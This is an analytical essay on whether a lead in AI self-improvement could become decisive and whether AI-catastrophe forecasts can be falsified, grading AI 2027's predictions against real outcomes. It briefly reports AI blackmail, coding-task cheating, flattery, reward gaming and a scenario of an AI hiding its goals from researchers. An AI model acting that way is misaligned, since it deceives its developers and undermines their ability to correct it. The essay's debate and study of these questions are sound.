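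The case of Anthropic's Mythos Preview is good evidence that delaying a model's release by a few months doesn't keep its abilities exclusive for long, but poor evidence about a model that nobody outside the company ever uses. In April 2026 Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says that by September an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, according to an American developer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a somewhat longer lag for Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, reports that Anthropic opened a Mythos model to the public, with some safeguards, in June. Rivals therefore had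 about three months before September to study a close relative of the withheld model.

Secrecy also has disadvantages for the leader. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training continuously on feedback from their own users, which rivals cannot copy. A laboratory that hid its best model to prevent distillation would lose that feedback and the revenue. This favours Christiano's position until AI can do enough of its own research that the leader no longer needs customers.

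Companies could instead keep selling their models and police access more strictly. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, thinks direct copying may be simple enough to stop, but it's much harder to stop rivals from buying other people's conversations with a model. Rivals could also use spies. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major laboratories had said to him, "Of course we're probably penetrated by the CCP already." This is second-hand, but if it's right, a rival could obtain even an unreleased model.

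Limited computing power holds a follower back more than the leader's secrecy does. Suppose a rival with a tenth of the leader's computers steals the leader's self-improving AI. The rival can run only a tenth as many AI researchers and experiments. If research speeds up in proportion to both, and the leader makes ten months of progress at the pre-takeoff rate each month, the rival makes one. The theft briefly brings the rival level with the leader, but the rival then falls behind by another nine months of progress at that rate every month until it steals again.

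Export controls on chips could keep Chinese laboratories in this position. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, so the controls limit copying as well as ordinary training. Anthropic has a motive to say this because it has long campaigned for such controls, but the point about computing power can be judged without trusting Anthropic.

These limits would not help a leader against rivals that own as many chips. Between 5 February and 5 March 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each released a model that scored between 155 and 157 on Epoch AI's index, a spread well within the index's margin of error. A decisive strategic advantage requires a lead over all such rivals. Critics who cite the lag of open-weight models are using the wrong comparison, as are proponents who cite the chip shortage in China.

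Rivals could still rediscover the leader's methods despite all these measures, provided that they were already close to the trigger. Chow reports that Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's AI models, told a Beijing technology forum in March 2026 that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. If several laboratories are trying to automate their own research in similar ways, the leader's secrets matter less than how soon the next laboratory succeeds. At a tenfold pace, however, even a six-week lead would be worth fifteen months of progress at the old rate.

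### What to measure after a disputed trigger

People who disagree about whether self-improvement has begun can still measure how the gap between laboratories responds to a faster pace. If a rival is four months behind when the leader's pace doubles, the gap a year later will depend on how the speed of copying changed.

| What happened during the year | How long ago the leader was at the rival's level | Gap in old-rate progress |
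|---|---|---|
| Copying became twice as fast | 2 months | 4 months |
| Copying took as long as before | 4 months | 8 months |
| Copying stopped, and the rival stayed at the old pace | 8 months | 16 months |

If the lag in months stayed the same while the leader's advantage in ability doubled, judges who recorded only the lag would miss the change. They should therefore record both.

A two-month lag could also occur if the rival had doubled its own pace without copying anything. To distinguish copying from independent progress, judges could list techniques that the leader kept secret and find out when each rival began using them. If rivals adopted published techniques in weeks but took a year to find secret ones, they would be keeping up mainly by copying published work, and the leader could stop publishing at will. If both took about the same time, rediscovery would be the better explanation,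 and secrecy would help the leader little.

Comparing rivals would help isolate the role of computing power. If laboratories with as many chips as the leader kept up while those with fewer fell behind, that would be evidence that chips rather than secrets determine who can follow. Anthropic's decision to hold back its models could also test how much distillation matters. If it matters as much as the American agencies believe, the companies that relied on it should fall further behind Anthropic's private models in 2027, while Google and OpenAI should not.

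Both sides should say beforehand how likely they think each row of the table is. A critic might give the rows probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a proponent might give them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A two-month lag would then favour the critic by 6 to 1, an eight-month lag would favour the proponent by 6 to 1, and a lag that stayed at four months would favour neither.

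## The charge that AI catastrophe arguments cannot be falsified

Forecasters who publish probabilities like these in advance can turn out to be wrong. Critics say that the best-known people warning of an AI catastrophe avoid this risk, and that their claims are unfalsifiable. The philosopher Karl Popper called a theory falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it, and he thought only falsifiable theories could count as science. In arguments about AI, people use "unfalsifiable" for four different complaints.

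| Complaint | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| No observation could ever count against the claim | An example of one that would |
| No observation could count against it until it was too late to act | An earlier test of a premise that the claim needs |
| Its holders make no distinctive predictions | A forecast that their opponents would bet against |
| Its holders revise it after each failure | A version that they leave unchanged until the next test |

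One of these complaints can apply to a claim without the others. For example, "This parachute won't open" has a clear meaning and a single jump can refute it, but if it is true, the jumper finds out too late to do anything about it.

### The case against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the charge most fully. The three run Mechanize, a company that works to automate labour, so they have a financial interest in how the public sees AI, but readers can check their argument without trusting them. They criticise *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The book argues that current training methods give AIs goals that nobody intended, and that a superintelligent AI with such goals would kill everyone. It forecasts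 extinction whichever project builds the AI, rather than one project's lead over the others, but like forecasts of a decisive lead, it concerns what would follow a trigger that has not occurred.

Barnett and colleagues asked for a theory of training with testable implications for weaker AIs, and called a theory without them "functionally unfalsifiable". They agreed that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence from a superintelligent AI. As evidence that AIs have alien drives, the book's online appendix lists six kinds of bad behaviour, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and flattery by ChatGPT. Barnett and colleagues answered that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so the list fits human drives better than alien ones. They added that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone.

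Yudkowsky and Soares consider friendly behaviour weak evidence of an AI's goals, because developers trained the AIs until they behaved that way, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. According to Barnett and colleagues, the same reasoning would apply to a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office, since both generosity and a plot to poison everyone would explain the cookies. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people know from long experience that coworkers rarely poison anyone, but they have no such experience with AIs that could overpower them.

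Barnett and colleagues also accused Yudkowsky and Soares of never admitting a failure. They wrote that the two men had not foreseen language models or how easy it would be to make AIs with today's abilities friendly, and that after each surprise the two said their theory had been compatible with it all along.

The essay treats the theory as both contradicted by today's AIs and impossible to contradict. No single version of the theory can be both, but the charge makes sense as a dilemma. If the theory implies that today's AIs would plot against people, their good behaviour is evidence against it. If it implies nothing about today's AIs, their bad behaviour is not evidence for it, and the six examples don't belong in the appendix.

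Suppose someone who accepts the theory should have expected behaviour like that on the list with probability 0.9, and someone who rejects it with probability 0.6. The list then favours the theory by 1.5 to 1, but a complete absence of such behaviour would have counted against it by 4 to 1. Anyone who offers the list as evidence therefore has to accept that the behaviour of today's AIs could have counted against the theory.

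### Whether any observation could count against it

The AI researcher Alex Turner made the general form of this point in the comments on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, a post about MIRI's campaign to stop the development of advanced AI. He argued that people who became more confident of catastrophe after watching language models improve must have thought that some other result would have made them less confident. If H is the claim and E the evidence,

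P(H) = P(E) × P(H|E) + P(not E) × P(H|not E).

Someone might give catastrophe a probability of 0.5 and think there is an even chance she will see evidence that would raise it to 0.6. If she doesn't see that evidence, she must lower her probability to 0.4. Turner said that people sympathetic to MIRI tend to deny this.

One reply was that people can also learn by reasoning, as mathematicians do, without observing anything new. That is true, but the extra confidence then comes from an argument that others can check. Another commenter predicted that researchers would continue to have no clear theory of alignment, meaning how to give an AI the goals its makers intend. Finding such a theory would give him a reason to be less pessimistic.

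A harmless superintelligence built with today's knowledge of AI would also refute the book's own claim. *The title is reasonable*, a defence of the book, reads that claim as applying to AIs that developers grow through opaque training instead of designing piece by piece, in a world that understands AI no better than today's. If researchers learned to predict what the next model would do, the condition about understanding would no longer hold, and a harmless superintelligence built with that knowledge would void the forecast instead of refuting it. The main danger is that proponents could respond to a failed forecast by deciding that people had understood AI better than it seemed and that the condition was therefore never met, which is one of the defences Tetlock collected from political experts.

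### Kokotajlo's symmetry argument

Barnett had written in the same discussion that MIRI's researchers rarely make new predictions about what will happen before the catastrophe. Kokotajlo replied that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. He argued that people who call X unfalsifiable can only mean that X and some rival Y predict the same observations, which makes Y equally unfalsifiable. If pessimists and optimists expect the same things until superintelligence arrives, the optimists' forecast is just as untested. Optimists may still prefer their forecast, but they need another reason, such as a low initial probability of catastrophe.

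Kokotajlo is right in terms of Bayes factors. If the evidence doesn't favour Y over X, it doesn't favour X over Y. An optimist therefore can't count the years without a catastrophe as a success unless the pessimist considered them less likely than the optimist did.

The main rejoinder came from another commenter, Martin Randall, rather than from Barnett. Randall compared the claim that Jesus will come again with the claim that he won't. If Jesus came tomorrow, that would confirm the first claim and refute the second, but if he didn't, neither would be refuted. Kokotajlo answered that believers presumably give tomorrow some probability, so each day without a Second Coming is slight evidence against them. If they give it a one in 10,000 chance each year, a century without it favours the sceptics by only 1.01 to 1, while a single arrival would prove the believers right. Evidence can move the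 odds in either direction, as Kokotajlo said, but an arrival would move them far more than a century without one, which is Randall's point.

Randall also examined MIRI's first blog post, from 2007. He found predictions that an AI can earn money, be charismatic and prove the Riemann hypothesis. He thought they had aged very well but had been unfalsifiable when MIRI made them, because if one AI lacks charisma, a later one might still have it.

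Kokotajlo, who considered his own views similar to MIRI's but less extreme, asked whether Barnett would make the same complaints about him. Barnett said he would not call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years and tried to spell out his models. So Barnett objected less to the idea of an AI catastrophe than to how some of the idea's proponents argue for it.

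Kokotajlo partly agreed. He thought it fair to trust people less if they avoid bets and specific forecasts. He also believed he and Barnett had more concrete forecasting records than Yudkowsky, but he thought MIRI did better in this respect than the average intellectual.

### Predicting the end without the path

According to Barnett, Yudkowsky's defence is that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps on the way. Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to an AI's goals. They call the preferences of a mature AI "practically impossible to predict" but "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours. On their account, nobody should expect them to forecast what a given AI will want or how it will behave while it is still weak.

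Some endpoints are easier to predict than how or when they will be reached. Nobody can say when a particular radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it survives for an hour is less than one in a billion billion. A chess player can predict that Stockfish, a leading chess program, will beat her without being able to predict its moves.

Barnett accepted that such cases exist, but replied that people can predict the final state of a chemical reaction because they have strong evidence and a tested theory, and that he had seen nothing comparable for AI. He also thought the chess example relied on several unstated assumptions. Chess has two sides and a definite winner, but it isn't obvious that AIs would act as one side, that they would want to win, or that one side's gain would be the other's loss.

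Another commenter reasonably suggested that someone who predicts an outcome should also be able to predict the earlier events that follow from their reasons for expecting it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth may be unable to predict its colour, but should be able to say where in the sky it will appear beforehand. Fermi met this standard with his uranium pile. He calculated the threshold and could compare the neutron count with his theory as the pile grew.

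Predictions also have to be distinctive. Some people credit MIRI with foreseeing that AIs would find ways to collect rewards without doing what their designers wanted. One reader of a reposted copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues pointed out that researchers had seen this before MIRI existed. In a 1998 experiment, researchers training a program to ride a simulated bicycle rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. A forecast that AIs would go on doing this was correct, but MIRI's critics could have made it too.

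Another reader of the same copy objected to the demand for empirical evidence because some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable AIs. The reader wrote that a logical argument can still be sound in such a case, and that answering it by pointing to a lack of data is silly. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the argument without hearing it. But the conclusion can be no more certain than the premises together allow, and people can often test the premises before such AIs exist.

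### Hard to test, and possibly too late

Being hard to test doesn't make a claim false. If it did, the claim's denial, which is equally hard to test, would be false too, and they can't both be false. The difficulty should instead limit everyone's confidence, and near-certainty deserves the most suspicion. In 2024 Barnett put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20%, and thought several people at MIRI put it above 80% unless the world paused AI development. If no evidence so far distinguishes their views, the whole gap comes from arguments and initial assumptions, and neither side can cite the record to support its number.

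S.K., a LessWrong user who replied to the essay inline, gave a reason why the main test might come late. According to S.K., no known AI could take over the world or survive without people, and one that destroyed them would gain nothing. An AI that cannot win is unlikely to try, so on this view the lack of takeover attempts so far is expected whether or not AIs have dangerous goals. The first informative case would be an AI strong enough to succeed.

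Barnett and colleagues replied in advance to this kind of argument. They argued that AIs would pass through stages between helpless and unstoppable, and compared AIs at those stages to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which cannot conquer the world. Such AIs could resist control in some situations but not in others, so their developers would see the problems and correct them. They added that developers had already made language models much more obedient in this way, from GPT-1 to GPT-5.

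S.K. answered with AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025. In it, a company successfully corrects several generations of AI, then builds one whose reasoning its researchers can't read. They don't notice that its goals have gone wrong until its successor is working against them. The scenario isn't evidence, but it raises the central question of whether AIs of middling power would reveal bad goals. The test comes in time if they do, but may not if they can hide them. Researchers can study this now by training a hidden goal into a model and checking how often other researchers, who don't know the goal, can find it.

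### Revising the claim after it fails

Critics have the most material for the complaint that Yudkowsky does not revise his views. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, observed in its review of the book that AI had changed a great deal since 2022 while Yudkowsky's pessimism had not. That could mean no evidence affects his view, or that the good and bad news roughly balanced out. Lawfare called the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions. This is a milder criticism than calling it unfalsifiable, since the answers could count against the thesis.

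Garfinkel originally meant to write that a "dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief" about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career. According to his later reflections on *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, he realised he wasn't sure he could defend this claim. Even if he could, changing one's beliefs is not a fault in itself, but it becomes one when people change their reasons and keep the same conclusion whatever the evidence.

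The writer 1a3orn offered an explanation for that pattern in *On Those Undefeatable Arguments for AI Doom*. *Against doom and pause AI* summarises the essay as saying that people believe in inevitable doom mainly because the idea is compelling and spreads well, rather than because a particular argument convinced them. If that is true, refuting one argument will not change their minds, because they will move to another, and a long list of arguments does not show that their case is strong.

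This explanation has a weakness, since it concerns why people believe something and not whether it is true. The belief that everything will be fine is also appealing, and people may hold it for equally poor reasons. *Against doom and pause AI* is more useful for how it selects counterarguments. It includes only those that overlap little and would, if proven wrong, considerably strengthen the case for inevitable doom. Proponents of the doom case could apply the same standard to their own premises by saying in advance which ones would lower their probability of catastrophe if refuted, and by how much.

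### When success leaves no one to record it

If a forecast of extinction comes true, nobody will be left to score it. This is a further problem, and making the forecast more precise doesn't solve it.

Imagine a hundred worlds in which someone forecasts a 0.9 probability of extinction if a trigger occurs, and suppose this figure is exactly right. The trigger occurs in fifty of the worlds. Everyone dies in 45 of these, and people survive in five. Across all the worlds, survivors can record fifty void forecasts, five failures and no successes, so every forecast they can score counts as a failure even though the forecaster was accurate.

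One can extend this to forecasts that sometimes leave a witness. Let p be the true probability of B given A, and let s be the share of successes that leave someone to record them. The success rate in the surviving records is then

ps / (ps + 1 − p).

| Share of successes that leave a witness | Success rate recorded for an accurate 90% forecast |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 10% | 47% |
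| 0% | 0% |

Suppose a forecaster cares only about penalties that somebody will be left to calculate. The same formula gives the report that minimises her expected penalty. If success means extinction, she does best by reporting zero, whatever she believes. Forecasters have the opposite incentive, to exaggerate, when people check forecasts only after a catastrophe.

Still, proponents can't use this problem to dismiss a failed forecast. Suppose the trigger occurs and people survive. A forecaster who gave extinction a probability of 0.9 gave survival 0.1, and one who gave extinction 0.1 gave survival 0.9. Survival therefore favours the second forecaster by 9 to 1, even though nobody would have been left to record the extinction that would have favoured the first.

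People can bet on extinction if the pessimist is paid in advance. Under the reposted essay by Barnett and colleagues, two readers discussed a deal in which the optimist would pay $1,000 immediately and the pessimist would pay back $2,000, adjusted for the growth of global share prices, at the end of 2034. A pessimist who cares only about expected returns should accept if they see more than a 50% chance that by then everyone will be dead or money will be worthless. Such a bet measures how strongly people hold their beliefs before the outcome, but the pessimist still can't get credit for being right.

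### The anthropic shadow

In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described a similar difficulty with using the past to estimate risks, which they called the "anthropic shadow". People can't find in their own history a catastrophe that would have prevented them from existing, so disasters of that kind may look rarer than they are.

Suppose a type of disaster has a 50% chance of occurring in some period and, when it occurs, a 90% chance of killing everyone. In 50% of histories it doesn't occur, and in another 5% it occurs and people survive. One in eleven of the histories with survivors contains the disaster, so survivors who relied on that frequency would estimate the risk at about 9% instead of 50%.

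If self-improving AI always caused extinction, anyone alive to look back would see a past without it, however likely it had been. A proponent might conclude that its absence in the eighteen years since 2008 is no evidence about the trigger rate.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejected this kind of reasoning in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). The bias disappears if survivors also count their survival as evidence. Suppose the risk of the same disaster is either 50% or 10%. Among survivors, the probability that the disaster never happened is 0.91 at the higher risk and 0.99 at the lower, so a history without it favours the lower risk by only 1.09 to 1. But the probability of surviving is 0.55 at the higher risk and 0.91 at the lower, so survival also favours the lower risk, by 1.65 to 1. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.8 to 1, the same result as ignoring the anthropic shadow and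 dividing the probabilities of no disaster, 0.9 by 0.5.

The central question is whether people may count their own survival as evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner would be wise to suspect that they meant to miss, even though he wouldn't be there to wonder about it if they hadn't missed. Christopher King, writing on LessWrong in 2023, argued that the anthropic shadow is also inconsistent over time, because people planning for a dangerous period would want their later selves to learn from having survived it.

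The anthropic shadow argument is stronger for disasters in the distant past, since nobody was alive beforehand to make a prediction. That defence doesn't work for AI, because someone alive in 2008 could have written down how probable eighteen years without the trigger would be at a high rate and at a low one. If she is alive in 2026, she can compare the two probabilities, and the absence of the trigger still favours the lower rate.

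### A decisive lead would leave witnesses

A decisive lead is easier to score than extinction, because the leader's staff, its rivals and their governments could all observe it. The exception is a lead that ends almost at once in everyone's death, as Yudkowsky expects. But even if half of all decisive leads ended that way, accurate 90% forecasts would be recorded as coming true 82% of the time, which is only a slight distortion.

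If an AI could do all of a laboratory's research without people, and rivals with similar resources were still close behind two years later, that would be strong evidence against any forecast that gave a high probability to a decisive lead within that time. The evidence would also arrive while people could still change their plans. Confirmation might come too late to be useful, since a project with a decisive lead could prevent others from responding. The complaint about timing therefore applies much more to confirming the forecast than to refuting it.

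The complaint that fits best is that the arguments lack distinctive predictions about the years before the trigger. Yudkowsky did make some in 2008, that AI designs would be incompatible and that computing power would play a small role, and they failed. By 2021 his view was compatible with nearly everything Christiano expected in the near future. Proponents can still argue that speed or secrecy would keep the leader ahead, but if they adopt this argument only because the earlier ones failed, the complaint about revision applies too. Lakatos, who thought a single failure seldom refutes a theory, judged such changes by whether they led to new predictions that came true.

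A forecaster can expect a fast takeoff without being open to either complaint. Kokotajlo also considers a fast takeoff likely, but his model's forecast for November 2026 was precise enough to be proved wrong, and his group reported the miss and changed its forecast.

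## Judging fast-takeoff theory as a research programme

When a prediction fails, scientists often change the theory behind it. Some of these changes have led to discoveries, and others have only hidden the failure. Lakatos tried to tell the two apart in a 1970 essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. He proposed judging a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme, by what its changes had led people to discover.

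### The hard core and the protective belt

A research programme has a hard core, a few central claims that its supporters have decided not to give up. The core usually predicts nothing by itself. An astronomer can't work out where Mars will be tonight from Newton's laws alone. She also needs the positions, masses and speeds of the Sun and planets. Lakatos called such extra assumptions the protective belt. When a prediction fails, supporters change something in the belt and keep the core.

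Lakatos accepted changes that protect a theory from failed predictions only if the changes were progressive. A change is theoretically progressive if the new version predicts a fact that people would not otherwise expect, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true. A programme is degenerating if its changes only absorb failures, or if its new predictions keep failing. When Uranus and Mercury strayed from their predicted orbits, Newton's followers blamed an unseen planet each time. Both changes were theoretically progressive because they gave astronomers a new planet to look for. Astronomers found Neptune, which was disturbing Uranus, but Vulcan, the planet proposed to explain Mercury's orbit, did not exist, so only the first change was empirically progressive. If astronomers had said merely that "something" was disturbing Mercury, they would have protected Newton's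 laws without predicting anything.

Lakatos asked only that a research programme's predictions succeed every now and then. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains, a programme earns no credit for a prediction that its rivals or conventional wisdom would also have made.

Lakatos also valued changes that scientists had planned. Newton began with a single point-like planet moving round a fixed sun. He knew this was false and roughly how he would correct it. He would let the sun move, add more planets, and then give them size and spin. Lakatos thought that Marxists, by contrast, explained each failed prediction only after the event.

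### A core for fast-takeoff theory

Proponents of a fast takeoff have no official list of claims they refuse to give up, so anyone applying Lakatos's scheme has to reconstruct this core. The verdicts below rest on one reconstruction, and a different one could change them. A fair version contains two claims. The first is that AI can take over the research that improves AI. The second is that once it does, the gains will build on one another strongly enough to carry AI far beyond human ability within a few years at most. Yudkowsky in 2008 and the AI Futures Project in 2026 could both accept this wording, although they disagree about much else.

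The claim that one project will pull far ahead fits better in the protective belt than in the hard core. Yudkowsky had a fallback forecast in which many AIs together leave people behind, and he now expects extinction whichever project builds a superintelligent AI. Proponents could therefore drop the forecast of a decisive lead and keep their programme, but the survival of the hard core would not make that forecast right.

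### Thorstad's attack on the core

The philosopher David Thorstad disputed the core's second claim in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argued that the theory depends on intelligence growing at an accelerating rate for a long time, and that such growth is unusual enough to require strong evidence. He gave several reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. One slow step can hold back a whole process, even if the others speed up. Hardware eventually reaches physical limits. Intelligence also seems to grow more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, for example, programmers have needed exponential increases in computing power for roughly steady gains in playing strength.

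His evidence that ideas get harder to find includes computer chips. Economists estimate that doubling chip density every two years now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But the same figures can support a reply. The increase came over roughly 21 doublings, so each doubling made the next about 15% harder. Growth in density looked steady because companies kept hiring researchers. An AI that does research would change both the supply of researchers and the difficulty of the problems.

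Suppose software ideas get harder to find at the same rate as chip ideas, so that each doubling of software efficiency takes 15% more research than the last. After each doubling, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. If that doubles research output, the next doubling takes 1.15 ÷ 2, or about 58%, as long as the last. If experiments also need computing power, which matters as much as labour but doesn't grow, doubling the labour raises research output by only 41%, and the next doubling takes 81% as long. Progress accelerates in both cases, even though ideas get harder to find. In the second case, it would slow down if each doubling made the next more than 41% harder.

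Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reply similarly in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that past progress in software makes such acceleration a real possibility. Their reply shows that ideas getting harder to find doesn't by itself rule out an explosion. It is less effective against Thorstad's point about chess. The programme's core includes the claim that AI will far exceed human ability, and running twice as many researchers doesn't make any of them much cleverer.

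The dispute also shows that this core is easier to test than Newton's. Researchers can measure how much harder each software improvement makes the next one, and how much more research it makes possible. If the difficulty consistently rises faster than the amount of research, proponents will have a reason to give up the second claim, and no change to the belt can remove that reason.

### What the revisions predicted

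Proponents have made four main changes to the protective belt. They originally expected takeoff to start with a "seed AI", which programmers would design by hand to rewrite its own code, and now expect it to start with a trained neural network. At first this change only accommodated an unexpected development. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that fast gains could come before an intelligence explosion, but he added no forecast that gradualists would have bet against.

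Kokotajlo had more success with the same idea. Also in 2021, he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about the future of trained networks. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged in 2025 that someone who didn't check the date might take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years." The blog's author helped write the AI 2027 scenario, so he was a sympathetic judge. The story also stopped before any takeoff. Its success is stronger evidence of Kokotajlo's understanding of trained networks than it is for the core.

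Proponents also came to accept that AI needs vast computing power. Their revised theory predicts that companies will keep buying more of it, as they have so far. But Hanson had already attributed AI's successes mainly to cheaper computers, and gradualists also expected enormous investment. By Lakatos's standard, the revision corrected a mistake but doesn't count as a new prediction. It also weakened the case for a decisive lead, since companies that can afford such computers tend to have well-equipped rivals.

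Replacing one hidden project with a few large companies did produce a new prediction. AI 2027, published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind it in late 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. The scenario's most direct forecast about the size of a lead was therefore too large, which favours the critics.

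The last change lengthened the takeoff from days or weeks to months or years. Yudkowsky had already allowed for two years in December 2008. In February 2026, Kokotajlo expected about one year between the full automation of coding and superintelligence, and Lifland expected about two. A longer takeoff makes the theory easier to test, because AI should measurably speed up research before it becomes superintelligent. AI 2027 predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would make software research at the leading company 1.9 times as fast.

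That prediction has probably come true at Anthropic. METR's best guesses are that the company's overall progress doubled in pace and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which implies that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If software supplied half of the old pace and computing power kept growing as before, software research must have become about 2.4 times as fast, though the uncertainty in METR's measurements allows anything from 1.4 to 3.8. The forecast was also bold, since Greenblatt, on the same assumption about software, had expected a figure between 1.3 and 1.6 during 2026, and the scenario's writers had judged in February that the prediction was running late.

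This is the programme's best success so far, but its proponents share the credit with Christiano, who also expected AI to speed up its own development before any takeoff. The result counts against the view that AI would make little difference to research, and it supports the core's first claim more than its second. On this reconstruction, the programme was degenerating when deep learning surprised its proponents. It has since become progressive in its predictions about the speed of research, but not in those about one company's lead.

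### How the authors graded AI 2027

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the scenario's predictions for 2025. For each of 15 numerical predictions, they estimated the pace of real progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means it was half as fast.

| Prediction | In AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
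| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Length of coding task that AI can complete | Rising along a published curve | 0.66 of the predicted pace |

Lifland and Kokotajlo reported an overall pace of about 65%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so a plain average would have given that subject almost half the weight. They instead grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave figures between 58% and 66%. The plain average was 75% and the median was 84%. They chose the method that made their scenario look worse, unlike the experts in Tetlock's study, who tended to choose defences that favoured themselves.

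The last row of the table shows how much a grade can depend on what counts as the prediction. The curve the group published in 2025 contained an error. Against the path their model implied, progress was slightly ahead of schedule, at 1.04. A strict judge should use the published curve, because readers could not have known about the implied path.

The speed-up of research was hard to grade for a different reason. In 2025 the AI Futures Project had overestimated how much AI was already helping, so later progress first had to close the gap between that estimate and the real starting point. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project (2026) said this grade was arguably too harsh, because AI had become much more helpful during 2025 and the METR study that lowered the starting estimate had not come out when the group published the scenario.

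Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of other forecasters' predictions for that year. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, the respondents expected a score of 88% on the same software test by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half. The scenario's mistake about the software test was therefore common, while its revenue forecast was unusually good. But a gradualist could have made the same revenue forecast, so its accuracy improves the authors' reputation more than it supports fast-takeoff theory.

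In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%, and used 75% when they extrapolated. They had removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 because these predictions were old. The poor result on SWE-bench therefore no longer counted, and some of the improvement may come from this removal. They also reported clear misses. The scenario predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened. The biggest error was about public attention to AI. They wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey to measure it, which is a familiar defence, but they still listed it as an error.

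Grading pace has its own weakness. Slow progress can only postpone the takeoff, so no pace above zero would refute the scenario. AI 2027 placed the takeoff in 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 25% it would end around 2036. As a second check, Lifland and Kokotajlo ask whether events are going in a different direction from the scenario. The narrow gap between companies is the best candidate so far for such a divergence.

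The group has also made changes of the kind Lakatos admired in Newton. In August it added the time that a company needs to retrain its models after finding a better method, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. It made this change because it had noticed that its model left out a real step, not because a prediction had failed. It also named other omissions it still had to correct, such as AI's effect on research into chips. The group's forecast dates have moved in both directions. They became later during 2025, but *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then reported that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

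### The same test for the rival view

Lakatos held that scientists should not treat a theory as falsified until a better one exists. Besides Christiano's gradualism, the best-known rival to fast-takeoff theory comes from the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform society as electricity and the internet did, and expect this to take decades. In slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes inventing new methods, building products and the slower process of people adopting them. He stresses that a capable model is still far from a useful product.

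The core of this view can fairly be stated as the claim that people and institutions set the speed at which AI changes the world. This claim rules out what fast-takeoff theorists expect. In the subtitle of a May 2025 post, Narayanan and Kapoor say that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts. *AI as Normal Technology* also describes superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

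The essay predicts that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Anyone who expects superintelligence should bet against both claims, so the claims meet Lakatos's demand for novel predictions. Forecasting tournaments can test the first. The second is harder to settle, because researchers cannot ethically talk people into seriously harming themselves, and a small donation to charity may not count as acting against one's interests.

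The record on adoption is mixed. The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI is only about 0.1% of world output, as one would expect if AI spreads slowly, but it would also be small just before a fast takeoff. Inside Anthropic, adoption was very fast: Claude's share of new code rose from a few per cent to more than 80% in about fifteen months. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that an AI company is the easiest possible case, because its staff know the product and need nobody's permission to use it. On its own, this answer would only explain away a failure. It would be progressive if it came with a forecast, for example that hospitals and courts will still need ten years to adopt AI that already works well, and the forecast then came true.

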